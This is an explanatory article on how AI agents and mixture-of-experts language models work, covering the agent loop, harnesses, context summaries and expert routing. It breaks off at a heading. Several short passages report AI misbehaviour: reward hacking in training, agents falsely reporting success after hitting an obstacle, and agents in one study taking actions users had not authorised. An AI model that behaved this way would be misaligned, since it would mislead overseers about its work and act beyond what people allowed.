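# AI agents and mixture-of-experts models: how they work, and whether agents can act without human intervention

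## Language models, and what the two terms refer to

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search files, run code or send messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the last. Mixture of experts is a way of building a language model so that only part of its network runs for each piece of text. The two terms often appear together because several companies now build mixture-of-experts models with agent work in mind, but the first refers to a system built around a model and the second to the model's internal design.

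A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT let people use one through a chat window.

### How a model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are whole common words and fragments of rarer ones, all from a fixed list. Nearly all of today's language models are versions of the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The paper's token list for English and German had about 37,000 entries.

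A transformer turns each token into a row of numbers (512 in the original transformer), passes the rows through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "I would like a", the token "refund" might get a high probability and "of" almost none. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. A model produces all its output this way, whether it is a poem or an instruction to pay somebody. The randomness is one reason the same request can lead to different answers.

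The calculation uses *parameters*, numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active for each token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token in this way is called a mixture-of-experts model. GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token.

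A *layer* is one stage of the calculation. The original transformer had six layers for reading the source sentence and another six for writing the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the writing half and given it many more layers. Each layer has two main parts with different jobs.

*Attention* moves information between tokens. Take the sentence "The kettle leaked, so I sent it back." The numbers for "it" are not much use until they carry something about the kettle. So the layer computes three rows of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols,

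Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If "kettle" gets a large weight, information about the kettle flows into "it". The original design ran eight of these comparisons side by side in every layer, each with its own parameters, so that different ones could pick up different relations. While a model is writing, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

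The *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately. Nothing passes between tokens at this point: the same small network runs on "kettle" and again on "it", each time with one token's numbers as its only input. (By now, of course, the numbers for "it" include whatever attention brought over from "kettle".) The formula is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

or, in words: multiply the token's numbers by one table of parameters, add a constant to each, replace anything negative with zero, then multiply by a second table and add constants again. In the original the first table widened 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second brought them back to 512. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives this fourfold widening as typical.

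In each reading layer of the original design, the two feed-forward tables hold about 2.1 million parameters, while attention holds about 1 million. Most of the layer's parameters are therefore in the part that handles one token at a time, which is why engineers who want to save computation start there. Mixture of experts replaces that single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them.

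The last term, the *context window*, is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. The user's request, any documents and the model's own earlier output all have to fit in it. The model has no access to anything outside the window unless software adds it. Long windows take a lot of computation because standard attention compares tokens in pairs, so ten times the text requires a hundred times the comparisons.

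Agents fill the window quickly because the result of every action adds to the text. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with a window of one million tokens, chosen so that everything an agent does on one task could fit in it. Three of every four attention layers in the model use a kind of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A large window does not guarantee that a model uses everything in it well.

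### How training shapes a model

*Pre-training* teaches a model to predict text. The training software takes a passage from a web page or a book, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some programming skill, so the model learns these too. The resulting model can continue text but isn't yet good at answering questions or finishing jobs, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, a stage they call supervised fine-tuning.

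*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, skipping the imitation stage. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a set format. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

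Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer comes out at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That score is old by now, but the general method is still current, and Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with a version of it.

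Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success, partly because it requires so many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have marked. A program can quickly compare a final number with the known result or run competition code against prepared tests. The method works less well where checking is slow. DeepSeek's developers had done little reinforcement learning on larger software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long.

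The other reason is that a program is harder to exploit than a model of human taste. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes a learned judge, which is a model trained on people's preferences, from a program such as a unit test. A learned judge scores some poor work too highly, and a long training run gives the model being trained many chances to find those errors. The score then rises without the work getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek's developers encountered this problem, and in the last stage of training their main model they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

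There may be no program that can check the answers to writing and other open-ended tasks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that these tasks have many valid answers, and that an answer can meet one part of a request and miss another. Researchers have tried giving a model a written list of criteria to grade by, which helps to separate the parts, but a model still does the grading.

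Automatic checks can also fail. Verma reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. Still, how easily a task can be checked gives a decent first guess about whether agents will be good at it. They are more likely to do well at fixing a bug that a test can confirm than at choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

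### The same model, with and without tools

A customer asks an online shop for a refund because a kettle arrived broken. In a plain chatbot, the model writes a few sentences about the shop's refund policy, and a person at the shop handles the request itself.

Now the shop connects the same model to its order records and payment system. The model produces a short structured request for the customer's order, and ordinary software looks up the order and adds the result to the model's context window. The model then produces a request to refund £40, and the software sends the money. The model itself is unchanged and still only produces tokens, but the shop has made it an agent by using software to turn some of those tokens into actions.

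None of this depends on how the model works internally. The shop could use a dense model or a mixture-of-experts model, and the customer couldn't tell which. Agents and mixture-of-experts models can exist without each other. DeepSeek-R1 was a mixture-of-experts model that, according to its developers, could not use search engines or calculators when it came out. Verma trained a search agent on a small model with 4 billion parameters before scaling up to mixture of experts. Solar Open 2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra combine the two. An "expert" in these models is a sub-network inside a layer and has no tools or task of its own.

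People use "agent" in different ways. Some of the customers in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserve it for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, while others apply it to more tightly scripted ones. On the strict usage, agents can act without people more or less by definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition doesn't specify how much a person is involved, so whether agents can act without people still has to be investigated.

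### Four questions in one

Whether agents can act without human intervention depends on at least four separate questions: whether people allow them to act alone, whether they can finish the work, whether people can depend on them, and whether they stay within their instructions. The refund can go wrong on any one of these even if the others are fine.

The shop decides what the model is permitted to do. It can let the payment go through at once or hold it until an employee clicks "approve", and the model is equally capable in both cases. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newer users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than they could handle. Anthropic sells those models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but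 permission and ability are still separate things to measure.

Finishing the work means finding the right order, applying the policy correctly and paying the right amount, all without human help. METR studies this kind of ability by giving models tasks that people have also done, and rating each task by how long the people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results for tasks relevant to AI research.

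If an agent gets 95 refunds out of 100 right, whether the shop can leave it alone depends a lot on which five it gets wrong. An employee can take over the foreign-currency refunds if all the errors occur there, but somebody has to check all 100 if the errors could be anywhere. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fails predictably can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

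The question about instructions is the easiest to overlook, because the result can look right even when the agent has exceeded them. Suppose the manager asks the agent only to check whether the customer is owed a refund, and the agent also pays it. The customer may well have been owed the money, but nobody had told the agent to pay. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on 286 tasks where such a step was possible. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised. The software never blocked the forbidden action, since being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Agents could complete every task without exceeding their authorisation.

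## What makes a system an AI agent

The shop's refund system became an agent once software could turn some of the model's tokens into payments, though not everyone would accept that as enough. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. Researchers use the word for a system that calls a tool, for one that pursues a goal over many steps, and for one that changes its behaviour over time. Even if two systems are both called agents, evidence that one can look up an order unattended is little evidence that the other could rebuild the order database unattended.

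### The main definitions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, cited in Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This includes people, robot vacuum cleaners and thermostats. The broad definition suits a textbook that covers both robots and chess programs, but it doesn't help much to distinguish today's systems, because nearly any program that reads input and changes something qualifies, whether or not a model influenced what happened.

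Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, including running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents. This definition excludes thermostats and plain chatbots. Anthropic could see single tool calls from its customers' systems but could not reliably link them into whole runs, so it needed a definition it could apply to one call at a time. A system that makes one tool call and stops therefore counts as an agent. The definition does not require a system to act repeatedly or to decide the order of its steps.

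*Building effective agents*, which Anthropic published in 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents by how the order of the steps is decided. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in code and the model fills in particular steps, whereas in an agent, the model directs the process and picks its own tools. A refund workflow might always sort the customer's message, fetch the order, ask the model whether the policy covers it, and then pay or refuse. An agent could fetch the order, find two kettles on it, ask the customer which one broke, and check whether the shop has already refunded that one. The programmer can list and test every path through the workflow in advance. An agent is useful when nobody knows what steps a job will need, but this also means nobody can test every path it might take, which is a reason to worry about it. Anthropic advises developers to pick the simplest design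 that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", a definition Lassiter and Bent quote. Because this definition includes independence, a system that stopped to ask a person would arguably be less of an agent. Lassiter and Bent themselves treat agency as a matter of degree. They sort existing tests and measures of agents under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. The headings describe reasonably well how these systems can vary, but they aren't enough to determine whether a result about one system applies to another.

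A combined definition is more useful for asking whether agents can work alone: an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results of the last. This definition takes the tools from Anthropic's study and the model's choice of steps from the distinction between workflows and agents, and it leaves open how much a person takes part. The programmer Simon Willison similarly describes an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

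### The loop, step by step

The model only produces text, so other software, which engineers call the *harness*, has to prepare the text that the model reads, run the tool calls, keep records and enforce limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents follow much the same sequence.

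1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call names a tool and fills in the details, such as a command and the folder to run it in.
3. The harness carries out the tool call, if its rules allow it.
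4. The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt. An error message goes in like any other result.
5. The harness sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model, which again produces a message or a tool call.
6. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it. The message may report finished work, or it may ask the user a question.

In the notation of Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the model's choice at step *t* is

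π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each a is an action, each o is an observation (what the environment returns), c is the context, and π, the *policy*, gives the probability of each possible action. The context is the model's only record of the run, so a result from step 3 can affect step 40 only if it is still in the context or stored somewhere the agent can look it up.

Codex sends the full history at every step, so the total amount of text sent grows quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds about 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the harness has sent about 5 million in total. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse most of the earlier computation, which keeps the amount of new computation manageable.

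The loop takes very little code. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, and the smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and one tool, which runs typed commands. The scores its developers report on a standard set of software bugs are in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times its size, though the tests used different models and were run at different dates. Most of the extra code in the large harnesses deals with safety, error recovery, cost, and add-ons.

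A harness may also limit how long a model runs, because a model can carry on uselessly for a long time. Google's Gemini CLI ends a session after 100 turns by default and aborts if the model makes the same tool call five times in a row. OpenCode, an open-source harness, asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Pi, a third harness, has no cap, which its developers document as a deliberate choice. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) includes such controls in its definition of a harness and requires at least one to work whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on tool calls meets that condition, but a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful doesn't.

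### A bug fixed in eight steps

Suppose the shop's refund software has a bug. Customers who bought with a discount code get back the full list price. The owner asks a programming agent to fix it, and gives it tools to search, read and edit files and to run commands. A run might go like this.

1. The model calls the search tool for the word "refund". The harness returns two file names, one for the refund code and one for its tests.
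2. The model asks to read the refund code. The text shows that the program multiplies the list price by the quantity.
3. The model writes a new test, in which a £40 kettle bought at 25% off should give a refund of £30, and runs it. The test fails with a refund of £40, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
4. The model changes the code to use a field called `price_paid` and runs the test again. The program crashes, because orders have no field of that name. The model had guessed it.
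5. The model searches for the place where the software defines an order. The result shows that the field is called `charged_price`.
6. The model corrects the name and runs the new test, which passes.
7. The model runs all the other tests, in case the change broke something else. They pass.
8. The model writes a short message describing the change, with no tool call, and the harness stops.

The agent took step 5, which nobody had planned, because the crash at step 4 entered the context and changed what the model was likely to do next. A fixed script of "find, edit, test" would have ended with broken code unless its programmer had foreseen this mistake.

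The basic loop did not require step 7, however. The model could have written "fixed" straight after the crash, and the harness would have accepted the message as the end of the run. De Macedo describes this failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and falsely reports success, and argues that ordinary code should check the result because instructing the model is the weakest control available. Hermes, one of the eleven harnesses, has such a check. If the agent has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes makes it continue the loop.

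### Where the loop came from

The cycle of reasoning, action and result goes back to ReAct, which Yao and colleagues built in 2022 on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Their main change was to let the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the context, so the model can use it to keep track of a plan or record what a search found.

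In most of its experiments, ReAct did not train the model but showed it a few handwritten examples (six for a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article). The model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer, and it had at most seven steps. Using the ReAct method, it answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.4% when it reasoned from memory. On a fact-checking task, the method did better than reasoning from memory, with 60.9% against 56.3%.

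Yao and colleagues read a sample of failures on the Wikipedia questions and found that invented facts caused 56% of them when the model worked from memory, and none when it used ReAct and could look things up. Of the ReAct failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Current harnesses use stuck detection to deal with this repetition.

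*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later challenged the explanation for ReAct's success. In a text game about household tasks, the gains depended on how closely the examples resembled the problem being solved, rather than on mixing thoughts with actions. Even small changes to the wording, such as synonyms, disrupted the gains. This is a good reason to doubt the original account of why thoughts help, but it gives less reason to doubt the loop, which later systems kept.

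Current systems rely much less on examples in the prompt, because developers now train models to use tools. They also give models more tools. Claude Code has 43, and it can run several searches at once but makes edits one at a time. The harness checks permissions, and some harnesses confine commands to an isolated part of the computer. ReAct stopped after seven steps, whereas an agent today can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, enough to fill its context window.

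### Planning and notes

During a long run, an agent needs a record of what remains to be done. Codex has a tool that only updates a written plan. Calling it doesn't change the user's files, but it puts the current plan back into the context, near the end. The four harnesses from large model companies that Barbaste and colleagues studied also all have a planning mode, in which the agent can read but not change anything until the user accepts its plan. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, this helps because people asked to approve dozens of separate actions start to ignore the requests, and a plan lets them judge the whole approach at once.

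Agents can also keep notes in files. Many harnesses look for a file of standing instructions in the project folder and add it to the prompt at the start. Harnesses differ in who may write notes that last from one run to the next. In Codex, a background agent with no network access reviews recent sessions and saves what seems worth keeping. Gemini CLI has a similar process, but it puts the proposed notes in an inbox for the user to review. Hermes keeps two files and limits them to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Reviewing notes takes the user time, but a mistaken note that nobody checks could mislead the agent in every later run.

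### Summaries and what they lose

When the context gets too long, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the old text and continue from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. Seven of the eleven harnesses do it automatically once the text passes a set length.

No moment is ideal for summarising an agent's context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a harness that waits until the window is nearly full leaves the model working with stale and mistaken text, while one that summarises at fixed intervals often interrupts unfinished work. *Slipstream* (2026) adds that models lose accuracy as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, and cites drops of 13.9% to 85%. That would favour summarising early. But Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied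 the trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and saw no measurable change in the scores of two models with million-token windows. An older model with a smaller window did worse with early summaries, scoring 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. For newer models, then, the timing may matter less than what the summary leaves out.

No summary can keep everything that might turn out to matter. *KVMem* (2026) argues that two different histories H₁ and H₂ can produce the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). For example, the refund run might be summarized as "correcting refund amounts for discounted orders; new test passes" whether or not the owner had said at the start to leave the code for exchanges alone. If the agent later finds the same bug in the exchange code, it can't tell from the summary whether she gave that instruction. A longer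 summary makes this less likely.

Salle and colleagues measured what summaries omit. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The prompt prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and writing a program that merely wraps the old one. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth. The experiment covered only two programs, and another model judged which rules were missing, so the exact rate is uncertain. The agent also did not necessarily break the rules that were missing. Summaries showed the same tendency in real sessions between programmers and agents, dropping instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

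Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's progress is saved on disk. If a summary omits half-finished code, the agent can reopen the file, but it can't recover an omitted instruction that the user typed only once, because that instruction isn't stored anywhere else. Most benchmarks score the finished program, so they barely measure the loss of instructions. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent still has its instructions after ten summaries.

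Summaries can also add false certainty. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts used by agent systems and found that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps. Once the old text is gone, the model cannot distinguish its own earlier plan from something the environment established. In the refund run, if the system summarized the history between steps 4 and 5, the guess that the field was called `price_paid` could be recorded as a fact. The proposed remedy is to compare each summary entry with the tool results and delete those that rest only on a plan or an interpretation.

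In experiments by Salle and colleagues, saving a full copy of the old context to disk did not raise scores, and the older model did worse with it. An agent needs some sign that information is missing before it will look for it. Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's harness, puts the user's earlier messages back into the context next to the summary. That seems a better approach for instructions in particular, since they are usually short.

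### Sub-agents and training

A *sub-agent* is a separate loop that an agent starts through a tool call. It has its own context window, works on one part of the task, and returns a result. The coordinating agent might send one sub-agent to read the payment code and another to read the tests, and receive two short reports instead of forty files. Sub-agents can work in parallel, and the coordinator's context stays small.

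The coordinator has to decide what to tell each worker, which raises the same problem as summaries. In Codex, a sub-agent can start with the full history or only the last few turns. The full history uses many tokens and is mostly irrelevant, but the last few turns may leave out the owner's warning about the exchange code. Permissions also get harder to handle. Claude Code's background sub-agents cannot ask the user questions, so the harness refuses any action that would have needed approval.

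Developers also use reinforcement learning on whole runs. DeepSeek used the same method for mathematics, but here the reward comes after many actions. If the refund fix passes a hidden set of tests, training makes all eight steps more likely, including the bad guess at step 4. Training favors useful steps over useless ones only after many runs, because useful steps appear more often in the runs that succeed.

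*CompactionRL* (2026) extends this process to summaries. When the context nears its limit during training, the model writes a summary and continues from that summary and its most recent steps. Training then adjusts how the model writes summaries as well as how it does the work, so summaries that lead to success become more common. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its own model in a similar way. This should help agents finish long tasks, but it may do little to help them follow instructions like "leave the exchange code alone" unless the reward also depends on whether they obeyed.

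### Hard cases

The definitions give different answers for systems near the boundary.

| System | Perceives and acts | Has tools for taking actions | Model chooses the next step from the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | Yes | Only if it can search again after reading |
| Nightly script that calls a model once | Yes, taken as a whole | No | No |
| Fixed pipeline of five model calls | Yes, taken as a whole | Only if a call includes tools | No |
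| Team under a coordinating agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the coordinator reads the results and can change course |

A chatbot whose software always runs one search and pastes in the results is a workflow. If the model can read the results, find them unhelpful and search again with different words, the system is an agent, though one that can do little damage. It would fail de Macedo's test, which requires an agent's tools to change the environment and not merely read it. That test seems too strict, because it would exclude ReAct's Wikipedia system, which could only read but is one of the systems the design comes from.

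A system can run without people and still not be an agent. Suppose a nightly script collects the day's orders at 2 a.m., has a model write a summary, and emails it to the manager. Nobody supervises the process, but the model doesn't choose what happens next, because the script sends the email whatever the summary contains. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls a single model call a "degenerate special case" of an agent call. This simplifies the theory, but it would make every chatbot reply the work of an agent.

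The five-call pipeline is a workflow even if each call is difficult and the last one checks the others. A workflow is not necessarily worse than an agent. Barbaste and colleagues mention an older system, Agentless, that fixed software bugs through a set sequence of locating, repairing and validating, and was competitive with agents of its time on one benchmark. If the pipeline's third call starts a loop that runs until some tests pass, that stage is an agent inside a workflow.

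Whether the coordinator of a team of models is an agent depends on what it can do after it hands out the work. *Building effective agents* describes a design in which a central model splits up a task, passes the parts to other models and combines their answers, and classifies it as a workflow. That label fits if the program always runs those three stages once. If the coordinator can read the answers, reject one and start another worker, it is choosing its next action based on the last result, so it is an agent. The same test applies to each worker. A worker with its own tools and loop is an agent, while one that answers a single prompt is just a model call. A team with twenty workers and an agent as coordinator may therefore contain anywhere from one to twenty-one agents.

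## How a mixture-of-experts model works

In a mixture-of-experts model, several *experts* replace a layer's single feed-forward network, and a small component called the *router* selects a few of them for each token. The attention part of the layer is unchanged.

Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023, is a simple example. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes its 32 layers, each with eight experts. The experts in a layer have the same shape but different parameters. Developers don't usually assign subjects to experts. Any division of labour develops as training adjusts the experts and the router together.

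### How the router chooses

The router has one row of parameters for each expert. It multiplies the token's numbers, x, by each row and adds up the results, which gives one score per expert:

h(x) = W x

It keeps the k highest scores (*top-k selection*) and uses softmax to turn them into weights. If T is the set of chosen experts, the weight of expert i is

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ), summing over the experts j in T

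and the output of the layer is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summing over the experts i in T

All other experts have a weight of zero, so the software skips them. This is where the saving in computation comes from.

Suppose the token "kettle" reaches a layer with eight experts and k = 2, and the router's scores are 0.3, −1.0, 2.0, 0.0, −0.4, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.2. Experts 3 and 6 have the highest scores, 2.0 and 1.0. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If the first number in expert 3's output is 4 and the first in expert 6's is 8, the first number in the layer's output is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 8, or about 5.1. The next token, "leaked", gets its own scores and might go to experts 1 and 6. In the next layer, another router selects from another eight experts.

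Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. The formula above is Mixtral's. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) applies softmax to all the scores before choosing experts, which in this example would give weights of 0.48 and 0.18. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, then divides each chosen expert's value by the sum of the chosen experts' values. That would give 0.55 and 0.45. All three methods pick experts 3 and 6 here, but they weight the outputs differently.

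Whether the softmax comes before or after the choice of experts matters for training. A router learns through the weights. If a larger share for expert 3 would have improved the prediction, training raises expert 3's score for similar tokens. With k = 1 and Mixtral's formula, the single chosen expert would always have a weight of exactly 1, so the router couldn't learn from the prediction. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained their routers with k above 1 and thought this was necessary. Fedus and colleagues got k = 1 to work by applying the softmax to all the experts, so that even a single chosen expert has a weight that can go up or down.

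### Total and active parameters

A model's *total* parameters are all the numbers it has learned, and its *active* parameters are those it uses for one token. For example, a reading layer of the original transformer has about 1.05 million parameters in attention and 2.10 million in the feed-forward network, which could be replaced with eight experts, each the same size as that network.

| Part of the layer | Total parameters | Active with k = 2 |
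|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| Experts | 16.78 million | 4.19 million |
| Router | 0.004 million | 0.004 million |
| Whole layer | 17.83 million | 5.25 million |

The new layer has nearly six times as many parameters as the old one but uses only about 1.7 times as many for each token. The router has only 512 parameters for each expert.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The total is less than the 56 billion its name suggests (eight times 7 billion) because only the feed-forward networks come in eight versions.

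DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three use experts. Each of those 58 layers has 257 experts. One processes every token, and the router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters in total.

- Total in experts: 257 × 44 million × 58 layers ≈ 656 billion
- Active in experts: 9 × 44 million × 58 layers ≈ 23 billion

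Including attention and the remaining parts, the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or about 5.5%, for each token. The experts account for almost 98% of all the parameters but only about 62% of the active ones. As long as k stays the same, adding experts therefore makes the model bigger but increases the computation per token only slightly, because the router is larger.

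Developers don't all count active parameters the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model with 31.7 billion parameters has 3.31 billion active without the table that turns tokens into numbers, and 3.75 billion with it. Small differences between published figures may therefore not be meaningful.

### Why routing can collapse

Early in training, the experts are about equally bad and the router's choices are arbitrary. If expert 3 happens to receive a few more tokens than the others, it gets more training and improves faster, so the router learns to send it even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to settle on the same few experts for every input. The other experts then take up memory but learn almost nothing, and the chips that hold the chosen experts have a queue of work while other chips sit idle.

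The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training tries to reduce. For N experts, the Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues uses

loss = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty (they used 0.01). With four experts, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ comes out as follows.

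| Situation | f | P | N · Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even use | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| One favourite | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.36 |
| One expert takes everything and the router is certain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| One expert takes everything but the router is almost undecided | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.12 |

The formula needs both f and P. The load on the chips depends on f, but f is a count that usually stays the same when the router's parameters change slightly, so training can't use f alone to adjust them. P changes smoothly, and multiplying it by f makes training lower an expert's probability in proportion to how overused the expert is. The last row of the table shows that a low value of the formula doesn't guarantee even use, though in that case a small change in the scores would be enough to send tokens to other experts.

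If most of a batch is computer code and two experts handle code best, the penalty pushes some of the code towards experts that handle it worse. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes this conflict between balance and specialisation, in which a stronger penalty spreads the work more evenly across experts but can make the model worse at predicting text.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposed a way to avoid most of this conflict. The software gives each expert a bias, an adjustable number that it adds to the expert's score when choosing the top k. After each batch, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights in the final sum still come from the original scores.

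DeepSeek-V3 changes each bias by 0.001 per step. Suppose two experts compete for a token's last place with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. If the first has been overloaded and the second underused for 15 steps in a row, their adjusted scores are 0.605 and 0.615, so the second gets the token. DeepSeek reports better results with this method than with penalties alone, though it kept a very weak penalty to stop any single text from relying on too few experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe later models that also use the method.

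### When an expert is full

Balancing works on averages, so an expert can still get too many tokens in a particular batch. The Switch Transformer ran on chips that needed to know the size of every calculation in advance, so each expert had a fixed number of places:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 250 tokens. If the router sends 300 tokens to expert 1, the last 50 skip the experts in that layer and go on to the next layer unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped this way. A higher capacity factor would drop fewer, but it reserves memory and computation for slots that often stay empty. DeepSeek-V3 balances tokens across its experts well enough to drop none.

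In another design, *expert choice*, the experts select the tokens. According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. This guarantees an even load, but several experts may take the same token while another token gets none. It's also awkward for a model that writes text from left to right, because whether an expert takes the tenth token can depend on the eleventh, which the model hasn't written yet.

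### Many small experts, and shared ones

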